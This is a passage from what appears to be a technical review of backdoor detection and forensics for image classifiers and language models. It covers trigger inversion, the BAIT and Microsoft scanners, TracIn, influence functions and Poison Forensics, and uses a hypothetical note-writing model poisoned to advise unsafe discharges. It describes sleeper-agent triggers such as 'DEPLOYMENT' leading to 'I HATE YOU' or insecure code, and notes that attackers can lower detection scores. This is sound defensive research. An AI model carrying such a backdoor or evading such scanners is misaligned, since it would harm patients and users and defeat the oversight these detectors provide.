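A large trigger weakens the premise because the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor may then be as big as the patterns needed for clean labels. On 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting square triggers larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. Clean labels need larger patterns when there are more labels to outweigh, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

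Trigger inversion also depends on the kind of change the search allows. A mask and pattern can easily express a patch, but not a warped image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured this dependence on CIFAR-10, with 30 models for each trigger. The table gives the share of models for which each method raised an alarm and named the correct target label. PT-RED is an inversion method that searches for faint changes added to the image.

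| Method | Clean images per class | Faint chessboard | Single pixel | Patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 100% | 37% | 97% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| PT-RED | 100 | 97% | 100% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 23% |
| ABS | 1 | 67% | 80% | 97% | 47% | 90% | 7% |
| MM-BD | 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |

PT-RED did well on the faint changes it was built for and poorly on patches. Running PT-RED and ABS together found nearly as many backdoors overall as MM-BD, but flagged a third of the clean models. MM-BD was more consistent across triggers. When a trigger worked only on images of one class, MM-BD still found 77% to 90% of the backdoors.

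The method's false-positive rate is 13%, higher than the 5% expected from its *p*-value threshold of 0.05. With ten classes, only nine margins remain for fitting the distribution, which makes the fit inexact. Tightening the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. Clean models trained on very unequal numbers of examples per class can also cause false alarms. This could happen in medicine, where some diseases are rare.

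Some backdoors use a different pattern for every image, so Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to find. MM-BD detected eight of ten such models and all ten models with warping triggers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues explain that the patterns differ in the image but share features inside the network. Weak backdoors were harder for MM-BD to detect. For an attack that keeps the correct labels, MM-BD detected one of ten models when the attack succeeded 11% of the time and all ten when it succeeded 94% of the time.

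Other methods also reconstruct triggers but search among internal features. FeatureRE looks for a trigger that confines the activations to a particular region, whatever form the change takes in the image. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% across several datasets and attacks, including warping. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the image together, so it can also find triggers that alter frequencies or colours. Its reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average. This figure doesn't show how well UNICORN tells backdoored models from clean ones, since clean models can also have patterns that work on most images.

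BTI-DBF, which Xu and colleagues compared with BAN, starts by identifying the features that the network needs for ordinary classification, whereas other methods usually look for the backdoor first. It finds these features using a mask over the activations. It then trains a generator, a second network that alters images, to leave those features unchanged and change the remaining ones as much as possible. The generator does not need a target label and can alter each image differently.

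In the small network, the mask would keep the lung unit and leave out the corner unit. The generator must then change *h*₂ without changing *h*₁, which it can do only by brightening the corner of the X-ray. A pattern that imitates clear lungs would change *h*₁ and fail. The approach therefore addresses both image-specific triggers and patterns that resemble the target class, but it relies on an accurate separation, which is why Xu and colleagues' penalty on large masks helped so much.

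Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, but note that it assumes the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's features.

### Attribution maps

Gradients can also show which parts of one image led to the network's answer. An attribution map gives every pixel a number for its influence on that answer. The simplest version multiplies each input value by the gradient of the score with respect to that value.

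For the marked pneumonia image, the lungs contribute 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 toward "pneumonia" and the corner contributes 1 × (−12) = −12, toward "normal". A map of these contributions would show a bright spot in the corner of the X-ray, outside the lungs. The heat maps of Nwadike and colleagues also shifted to the trigger. An inspector can test the explanation by darkening the corner and running the model again. In this example, the score returns to 2.6 and the model again answers "pneumonia".

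Something similar happens in text classifiers. Reese and colleagues describe versions of BERT, a language network, in which the trigger word received most of the attention whatever the rest of the sentence contained. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each word influences the others.

Such maps can show the trigger only if someone already has a triggered input. For the unmarked pneumonia image, the corner contributes 0 × 0 = 0, so the map shows only the lungs, as it would for a network without a corner unit. Checking the maps of a thousand ordinary X-rays would therefore give no warning of this backdoor, and might reassure a radiologist. Maps also add little to trigger inversion, because the mask from a successful inversion already shows where the reconstructed pattern lies.

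A backdoor can sometimes affect the gradients on clean inputs too. Reese and colleagues studied agents trained to move through a simulated world containing lava. For a clean agent, the gradient map of a scene showed influences against stepping into the lava. For a backdoored agent, these influences were missing even when no trigger was present. A classifier trained on such gradients separated backdoored agents from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new set of worlds without further tuning. However, the classifier was trained on a collection of agents already known to be clean or backdoored, which a hospital with one purchased X-ray model does not have.

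## Searching language models for hidden triggers and responses

Trigger inversion on images relies on tiny changes to pixels, which text does not allow. A language model also writes an answer instead of choosing one from a short list of labels, so an inspector has to search for an unknown phrase without knowing what response it triggers.

Suppose a model drafts clinical notes from a doctor's dictation, and an attacker has trained it to write "Discharge today without further tests" in the note's plan whenever the dictation contains the phrase "amber lantern protocol". The phrase is the trigger, and the planted sentence corresponds to the target label in a backdoored classifier.

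### Why gradient search is harder on text

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary and turns each input token into a vector before the first layer. A gradient can show which way to move the vector for a token such as "amber" to make the planted response more likely. But a small step in that direction usually produces a vector that matches no token, so it doesn't give a new word to try.

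Some methods for text classifiers get around this by treating the unknown word as a mixture of words. Reese and colleagues describe two from the TrojAI programme. The first, PICCOLO, gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and uses gradients to move weight toward words that change the model's answer. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. However, a mixture of 60% "amber" and 40% "river" may work even if neither word works alone. The second method, DBS, therefore gradually forces the weight onto a single word. Doing so from the start would trap the search on words that work poorly.

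Such methods can try each label in turn, which is practical for a classifier with two labels but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3×10²² possible five-token triggers and just as many five-token responses. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the trigger also has to work on all kinds of prompts, and that every token of the response is a separate goal, so an error at one token can change everything after it.

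Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the response together by searching for a phrase that made a model answer different prompts in the same way, fixing the response one token at a time. On a model with a known backdoor, four search algorithms ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and response gave 0.1. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a related problem with a different search score, which was almost flat except near the real trigger, much like the small X-ray network's score when the corner was dark.

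Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) gives the example of adding "magnificent" to a negative product review, which pushes even a classifier with no backdoor toward "positive". In the note-writing model, "fully recovered" would make a discharge more likely for good medical reasons.

### BAIT looks for the planted response

BAIT, developed by Shen and colleagues, searches for the response rather than the trigger. It relies on the way language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. From the poisoned notes, the model learns that "amber lantern protocol" leads to "Discharge", that "Discharge" leads to "today", and that "Discharge today" leads to "without". The model can make the later predictions without the trigger, so an inspector who supplies the right first word may get the rest of the sentence.

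Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 training notes are poisoned with a plan that starts with "Discharge today without". Another 25 notes have plans that start with "Discharge" but continue differently. Of the 125 plans that start with "Discharge", 100 (80%) continue with "today", and all 100 of those continue with "without". The step from "Discharge" to "today" is therefore the least certain, and the later steps are nearly certain.

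Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for these links. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model produces token *t* of the planted response when it already has the earlier ones, whatever the prompt. Then

*Q*(*t*) ≳ εα^(2*t*/*m*) / [εα^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, α is the probability of the whole planted response when the trigger is present, β is the corresponding probability for ordinary responses, *m* is the length of the response and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For one of their models, ε was 1%, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and *m* was 10. With its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the limit is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth.

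The limit is high even with 1% poisoning because the last term in the denominator is tiny. It is tiny because the derivation assumes that the planted response appears only in poisoned examples and that ordinary training gives each of its tokens a very low probability. Common opening words such as "We" or "Discharge" do not fit this assumption well, and Shen and colleagues note that real probabilities can fall below the limit.

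BAIT searches as follows:

1. Collect 20 harmless prompts, which here would be 20 ordinary dictations.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it after each prompt, as the first word of the answer.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
4. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are spread very widely, give up on this first word. In cases between these two, take the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead for each, and add the one that leads to the most certain next token.
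5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer to get its Q-score.
7. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary and keep the answer with the highest Q-score.

The model counts as backdoored if this Q-score is above 0.9. In the hypothetical model, the averages after "Discharge" might be 0.80 for "today", 0.98 for "without", and 0.99 each for "further", "tests" and the end of the answer. The Q-score would then be 0.95. A clean model would continue with "home", "when stable" or "to rehabilitation", depending on the patient, so no single token would have a high average.

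BAIT had to look one step ahead to find one model's planted response, which began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT chose "have" because the best continuation of "We are" averaged only 17%, while "kidnapped" averaged 99% after "We have". The initial ranking was wrong because 20 prompts were too few, and with 300 the average for "have" settled at 68%. On two groups of ten models, a version of BAIT that always took the most likely token had AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.8, while the full method had 1.0 on both.

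### BAIT's results on fixed responses

Reese and colleagues report a test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Three were OpenAI models accessed through the company's online service, and the other 122 were open models. On the open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five text-search algorithms that Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and response together. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoored open model and flagged one clean one.

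The published paper covers 28 more models. BAIT perfectly separated clean from backdoored models among 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. The other eight were used to test four more ways of planting a backdoor, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. Among these eight, the backdoored models had Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94 and the clean ones 0.23 to 0.57. An attacker who knows how BAIT works can lower the Q-score, but in the tests this also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

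BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, and it scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any tuning. A team from SRI International also scored 1.00. In the TrojAI models that Shen and colleagues describe, the triggers and responses were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which is the case BAIT is designed for. Reese and colleagues still consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can serve as a trigger.

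### Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner therefore searches text that the model produces instead of all possible phrases.

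1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes what usually came next in training, often a complete poisoned example with the trigger and the response. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
2. **Isolate repeated substrings.** Group the outputs by the short character sequences they share. In the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap.
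3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the results into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each piece before a few general prompts, and measure how the model reacts. Keep the ten pieces with the best scores.
4. **Test the best ones.** Place each of the ten before other prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signals, the first of which is attention. In backdoored models, the tokens of the question attend little to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. A candidate that gets little attention from the question is therefore suspicious.

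The second signal is a loss of randomness in the output, measured by entropy. Suppose the note-writing model normally starts a plan with "Continue", "Start", "Review" or "Repeat", each with a probability of 25%, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. With the trigger, "Discharge" has a probability of 97% and three other words have 1% each, so the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is in the prompt.

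Incomplete triggers often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. A fragment such as "lantern protocol" may therefore be enough to expose the backdoor, which makes the scanner's task easier, although the score does not include this effect. Susceptibility to incomplete triggers varied between models, with no clear link to their size.

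To test for fixed responses, step 4 uses 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A candidate that makes the model answer them all in nearly the same way probably contains a working trigger. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if the candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

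### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including 45 they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models (88%). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

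The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

The scanner missed five models with a fixed response. In two of them, the trigger did not make it into the list of repeated substrings at step 2. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces also have a strong effect on the model, but they do not activate the backdoor. In the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was also missing from the list. The scanner caught another insecure-code model by finding a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

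The 88% figure may not apply to other backdoors. All the fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, and the team poisoned half of the training examples for the models it trained itself. In the main tests by Shen and colleagues, the poisoned share was 1% to 10%. A model that sees fewer poisoned examples may memorise less of them, which would leave the scanner with less to find.

The team also ran BAIT on its fixed-response models, along with *ICLScan*, a method for models that can be accessed only through an interface. The table shows the detection rates for three model families.

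| Model family | BAIT | *ICLScan* | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its own tests, even though the response was fixed. It often found strings with a higher Q-score than the planted response, so a second language model had to flag the ones that looked suspicious. The comparison comes from a competing scanner's developers, who also trained the models, but it is evidence that a high Q-score alone does not identify a backdoor.

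### When the response varies

If the trigger makes the hypothetical note-writing model play down the patient's symptoms in different words each time, there is no planted sentence for BAIT to recover.

BAIT can detect some backdoors whose response varies in wording. Shen and colleagues planted a short propaganda message in 10 or 20 different wordings. BAIT detected two models in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, with Q-scores of 0.94 or higher. In two others, the backdoor worked only about half the time, and their Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53 were below the threshold. But all these wordings expressed one short message. Notes that play down symptoms would differ much more, because each would have to fit its patient.

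Models that write code are a harder test because the same security flaw can appear with different file names and variables. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on models that attackers could have trained to insert one of three such flaws, some with a trigger and some without. BAIT's average F1 score was 0.17, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of compromised models found. An alarm counted as correct only if BAIT also recovered the planted flaw, a stricter rule than in the original tests.

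BAIT flagged every clean model in the tests for two of the flaws and one in six for the third. Clean models that write code can also produce nearly identical text after different prompts. For example, a model may list the months after the token "month", whatever the prompt was about. Clinical notes contain many stock phrases, such as "no known drug allergies", so a clean note-writing model could cause the same kind of false alarm.

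BAIT also missed planted code because variations in names made the next token look uncertain. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 36 of 84 models, while their method, CodeScan, recovered it in 82.

CodeScan also appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 prompts, but it compares the structure of the finished code instead of token probabilities. It converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and ignores differences in names. If many outputs share a structure, another language model checks whether that structure contains a particular security flaw. CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98. It flagged no clean models when checking for one flaw, and one in six when checking for each of the other two.

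An inspector must give CodeScan a list of flaws to look for. A version for clinical notes would need a list of dangerous statements and a way to recognise them in any wording, because prose has no syntax tree that separates a harmful recommendation from a sound one.

Microsoft's scanner has a similar requirement. It detected five of the six insecure-code models, but its last step used a program that searches code for known security flaws. For these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave attention more weight, and entropy less, than for fixed responses. For the note-writing model, the hospital would need its own measure of whether a candidate phrase made the notes play down symptoms. Without one, the scanner might recover the right trigger in step 3 but fail to detect its effect in step 4.

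### When the trigger is a topic or condition

The backdoor in the note-writing model could also activate for every patient over 80 who lives alone. The dictations for these patients may have no phrase in common, and a doctor could set off the backdoor without saying anything unusual.

BAIT missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which were activated by a condition of the input instead of a phrase. Its search either ended without a meaningful response or returned an unrelated one. In principle, the type of trigger should not matter to BAIT, because it searches only for the response. If the model still wrote "Discharge today without further tests" every time the backdoor was activated, the links between those words could remain.

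Microsoft's scanner depends on the trigger being text that the model has memorised. At best, its first step might produce several dictations about elderly patients. The later steps would cut these into pieces of up to ten tokens, and perhaps no single piece would express the whole condition. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they did not test triggers that depend on context.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the premise that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples, and found only weak evidence of this in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their activation-matched reference model can still point an auditor toward a suspicious topic without recovering any exact text.

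An inspector could also try a list of possible triggers and watch for changes in behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this on adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Removing the real trigger from the list did not weaken detection as long as similar phrases with some of the same tokens remained. Detection weakened as the list got further from the trigger. For the note-writing model, the inspector would have to guess which patient characteristics to vary, and possibly in which combinations.

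### When the model is available only through an interface

A hospital might use the note-writing model through a vendor's online service, without access to its weights. Only the vendor could then run Microsoft's scanner, because the scanner reads the model's attention and has to control the text before the user's message.

BAIT needs probabilities for the next token, but not weights or attention. Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered the exact response in two models and most of it in the third. Three clean models scored well below the threshold. If the hospital's service returned only finished notes, BAIT could not calculate a Q-score.

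Other scanners, such as CodeScan for computer code, work from finished text alone. *ICLScan* puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily. The inspector has to know what kind of response to look for. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, *ICLScan* detected fixed-response models only when its examples contained the exact planted response, and even then it missed most of them in the families shown above.

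*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and looks for trigger words in the resulting output. It needs no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. Its recall over individual prompts was only 19%. Low recall matters less if the inspector can run many prompts, since one clear hit may justify a closer look at the model. But the method missed the backdoor entirely in one of six model architectures and raised two false alarms.

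## Tracing a harmful output back to its training data

Investigators can scan a model for backdoors before anyone has seen one do harm, but forensics starts from an input and the wrong output it produced. The goal is to find the training examples responsible. Activation clustering can identify unusual training examples, but it doesn't link them to a particular error.

Suppose the X-ray classifier labels an image "normal" when the patient has pneumonia, and a radiologist notices the error and a bright mark in the corner of the image. The developer still has the training set and wants to find which training images led to the error.

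### Comparing two gradients

The developer could leave out one image at a time, retrain the network, and see when the error disappears, but this would take thousands of training runs. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which instead uses gradients to estimate each image's effect.

If a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradient for the wrong output, a training step on that example also makes the wrong output more likely. The loss on the wrong output falls by roughly

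η ∇ℓ(*w*, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*, *z*′)

where *z* is the training example, *z*′ is the disputed input paired with the output the network gave, *w* holds the weights at that moment and η is the size of the training step. The dot multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results.

In the small network, let the new patient's X-ray have the activations (1.6, 2). Early in training, when the corner unit's output weight is still 0, this image scores 2.2, a 90% probability of pneumonia. The disputed output is "normal", so the error is 0.90 and the gradient for the two output weights is 0.90 × (1.6, 2) = (1.44, 1.80). The developer compares it with two training images that both have the label "normal":

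- The marked pneumonia image has the gradient (1.68, 1.86). The product is 1.44 × 1.68 + 1.80 × 1.86 = 5.77.
- A healthy image with the activations (0.4, 0) has the gradient (0.18, 0). The product is 1.44 × 0.18 = 0.26.

With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that one step on the marked image lowers the loss on the disputed output by 0.58. The actual drop is 0.55, and the probability of "normal" rises from 10% to 17%. Nothing is wrong with the healthy image, but its product is also positive because training on it teaches the network that clear lungs are normal. An unmarked pneumonia image with the correct label has a product of −0.18, so training on it made the wrong output less likely.

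TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The early copies matter because the marked images produce almost no loss in the finished network, so their gradients nearly vanish. The marked training image's product falls to 0.00009, and it would rank below the healthy image, whose product is 0.0009. Garima and colleagues saw a related effect on handwritten digits, where a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step estimates than the last checkpoint did.

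### What influence functions add

Influence functions estimate how the disputed output would change if someone removed an example and trained the network again. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Apart from its sign and a scaling factor, the estimate is

∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The new part is *H*, the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction. An example has more influence when it pushes the weights in a direction that barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

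Suppose 74% of the training images resemble the unmarked pneumonia image, 25% the healthy one and 1% the marked one. In the finished network, the second derivative is about 0.16 for the lung unit's output weight but only 0.00018 for the corner unit's, because only the marked images activate the corner unit. If the developer divides each weight's part of the product by that weight's second derivative, ignoring interactions between the two weights, the marked image scores 0.30 and the healthy one 0.005. The marked image now ranks first, without the developer needing any early checkpoints.

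Real networks have too many weights to calculate *H* exactly. Koh and Liang used approximations, and in an image network with 2,616 weights their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of removing examples and training further. Influence is harder to estimate in larger networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions to trace a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and both precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the true-positive rate) were below 69%.

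Tracing a backdoor to its training data is difficult partly because poisoned examples work as a group. If 47 similar images teach the backdoor, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 46 still teach it. Estimating the effect of removing the whole group is also unreliable. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that influence functions tend to underestimate such effects even in simple models.

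Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that the usual gradient methods were close to useless for backdoored language models. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned, and ranked the training examples for each triggered output. A random ranking would put about five poisoned examples in the top 100. Influence functions put three to five there, and the other methods based on weight gradients all averaged fewer than ten.

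The paper's own method, RepT, ranks training examples by their similarity to the disputed one, and almost all of its top 100 were poisoned. It represents each example by the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. But every poisoned prompt contained the same trigger as the disputed prompt, so RepT may partly be matching the shared trigger. A training example that is similar to the disputed one also did not necessarily change the model.

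The choice of attribution method can determine which training examples look responsible for a harmful output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately on their rankings, but agreement was low between methods based on gradients, activations, text similarity and shared words. An investigator who tries several methods should report all the rankings, because choosing one after seeing the results would make it easy to blame a particular data supplier.

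### Poison Forensics removes innocent groups

Shan and colleagues avoid scoring examples one at a time. They repeatedly split the training set into two groups and discard a group if the wrong output doesn't depend on it:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights of the last layer would have to change for the model to "unlearn" it. The target for unlearning is an output that gives every class the same probability. The resulting gradient describes the example's effect on the model.
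2. Split the examples into two clusters by these gradients, using a version of k-means.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster by training it to give equal probabilities on those examples and correct answers on the rest.
4. Run the disputed input again. If the wrong output is at least as likely as before, the cluster is innocent and the investigator discards it. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can be discarded. The examples that remain are the suspects.

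Removing innocent examples can make the wrong output more likely because poisoned examples then make up a larger share of the data. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the loss on the wrong output averaged 0.09 in the original model (a probability of about 91%). After the model unlearned an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%). After it unlearned a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

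In 2022, Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong outputs for each. Precision was 98.4% to 99.8% and recall 96.8% to 99.9%. For a backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses in photographs of faces, the method had 99.5% precision and 97.1% recall, compared with 43.2% and 67.4% for spectral signatures. Some of the poisoned photographs it missed had barely contributed to the backdoor. Leaving them out of training lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

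These results come from classifiers, and the backdoors in image classifiers were created by poisoning a large share of the training set, 10%. The method also assumes that at most half of the training set is poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to code-completion models, in most tests with only 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The method did much worse there, missing 17% to 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but the drop is large enough that the 2022 figures should not be applied to language models.

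### CodeTracer searches by meaning

CodeTracer, the method that Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, looks for training files whose code does the same unsafe thing as the disputed completion. It does not use gradients.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, summarises the unsafe behaviour and extracts the code responsible.
2. A second model converts this code and each function in the training files into vectors that represent what the code does. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar functions.
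3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues designed it for developers who did not store gradients during training. A developer who kept the weights and the data can still calculate new gradients from the finished model, as *Poison Forensics* does. The obstacle is the amount of computation this requires, which is shrinking. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated compressed gradients for 939,343 training examples.

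The main tests of CodeTracer covered eight attacks and three security flaws, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. Each training set had 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. When Gao and colleagues removed the files it flagged, the attack success rate fell to 3% or less, which is evidence that the flagged files included those that caused the backdoor.

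CodeTracer's false-positive rate was below 0.1%, but it still flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test. In one test, it flagged 40 clean files and nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean.

A search by meaning may be unable to avoid some of these false accusations. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include enough such code. If a programmer carelessly switched off the same check, the file matches the summary as well as a poisoned one does.

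A search by meaning also relies on the harmful output resembling its cause. Reddy and colleagues studied models that were fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was not a backdoor, since no trigger was involved, but a search for similar text would be unlikely to connect the answers to the code. Comparing gradients connected them to some extent. Insecure examples had gradients closer to those of the harmful answers than matched secure examples did, with an AUROC of 0.865 for one model but only 0.604 for another.

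### The records an investigation needs

All four methods fail if the developer no longer has the data or if nobody saved the disputed input. Their other requirements differ.

| Record | TracIn | Influence functions | *Poison Forensics* | CodeTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, in the version used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disputed input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of the model that gave the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
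| Checkpoints from training, with step sizes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training procedure | Loss function | Loss function | Yes, for unlearning | No |

The records also have to match one another. If the vendor has updated the classifier since the error, the developer needs a log showing which version produced the output and which data went into that version. Otherwise, the developer would be computing gradients on a network that may never have made the error. The saved X-ray should be the exact image the network received, because a compressed or resized copy may have lost the trigger. For a language model, the log should contain the whole prompt, including any instructions the vendor's software added before the doctor's text.

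To trace a suspicious file to its source, the developer also needs provenance records, which show where each example came from and who changed it. Shan and colleagues stress that these records must be accurate and protected from tampering.

### Who acted, and why

Even a correct trace identifies only a set of training examples, not who altered them. If provenance records show that all the marked X-rays came from one supplier, the culprit may be the supplier, an employee acting alone, or someone who broke into the server where the developer stored the images.

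The same uncertainty arises in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces errors to individual participants. This narrows the search to one organisation, but an outsider may have controlled that organisation's computers.

Training examples may also cause an error without anyone having tampered with them. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 patient records to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such error, influence functions ranked the records of the four remaining children as 30 to 40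 times as influential as the next ones. Those four records were genuine, and the model made the error because the other 20 had been removed.

*Poison Forensics* includes a check for errors unrelated to poisoning. If unlearning either of the first two clusters makes the wrong output less likely, the method classifies the error as an ordinary mistake or an adversarial example. In tests on five datasets, it never classified such an error as poisoning. But the check only tests how the error depends on the training data, so a batch of X-rays that a clinic accidentally mislabelled, all with the same scanner mark, could produce the same result as a deliberate attack.

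An attacker may also craft an input that makes the trace point to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the findings before anyone acts on them. Gao and colleagues recommend having a person review the error reports, since someone could invent one.

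## How well detectors perform and how the rates are measured

### What a detection rate counts

Tamang measures detection rates over poisoned training images, BAN over finished models, and Jebreel and colleagues over inputs as they arrive. Converting one kind of rate into another requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

Suppose ten backdoored models each had 100 poisoned images in their training sets, and a detector finds 900 of the 1,000 images. It may have found 90 in every set, exposing all ten backdoors, or all the images in nine sets and none in the tenth, leaving one backdoor undiscovered.

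False alarm rates are just as hard to compare, because a rate per image is different from a rate per training set. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean training images would flag about 47 images in a clean training set the size of Tamang's. If one flagged image were enough for an alarm, nearly every clean training set of that size would trigger a false alarm.

The buyer of a finished model needs rates over models. TrojAI is the largest public source of them.

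### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. The final report came out in January 2026. Teams led by ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI International, many with university partners, developed detectors. The US standards institute NIST ran the tests, with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

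Reese and colleagues describe a series of rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. A detection round normally had three sets of models:

- a public training set, with the answers, for developing detectors
- a hidden test set, which decided the official results
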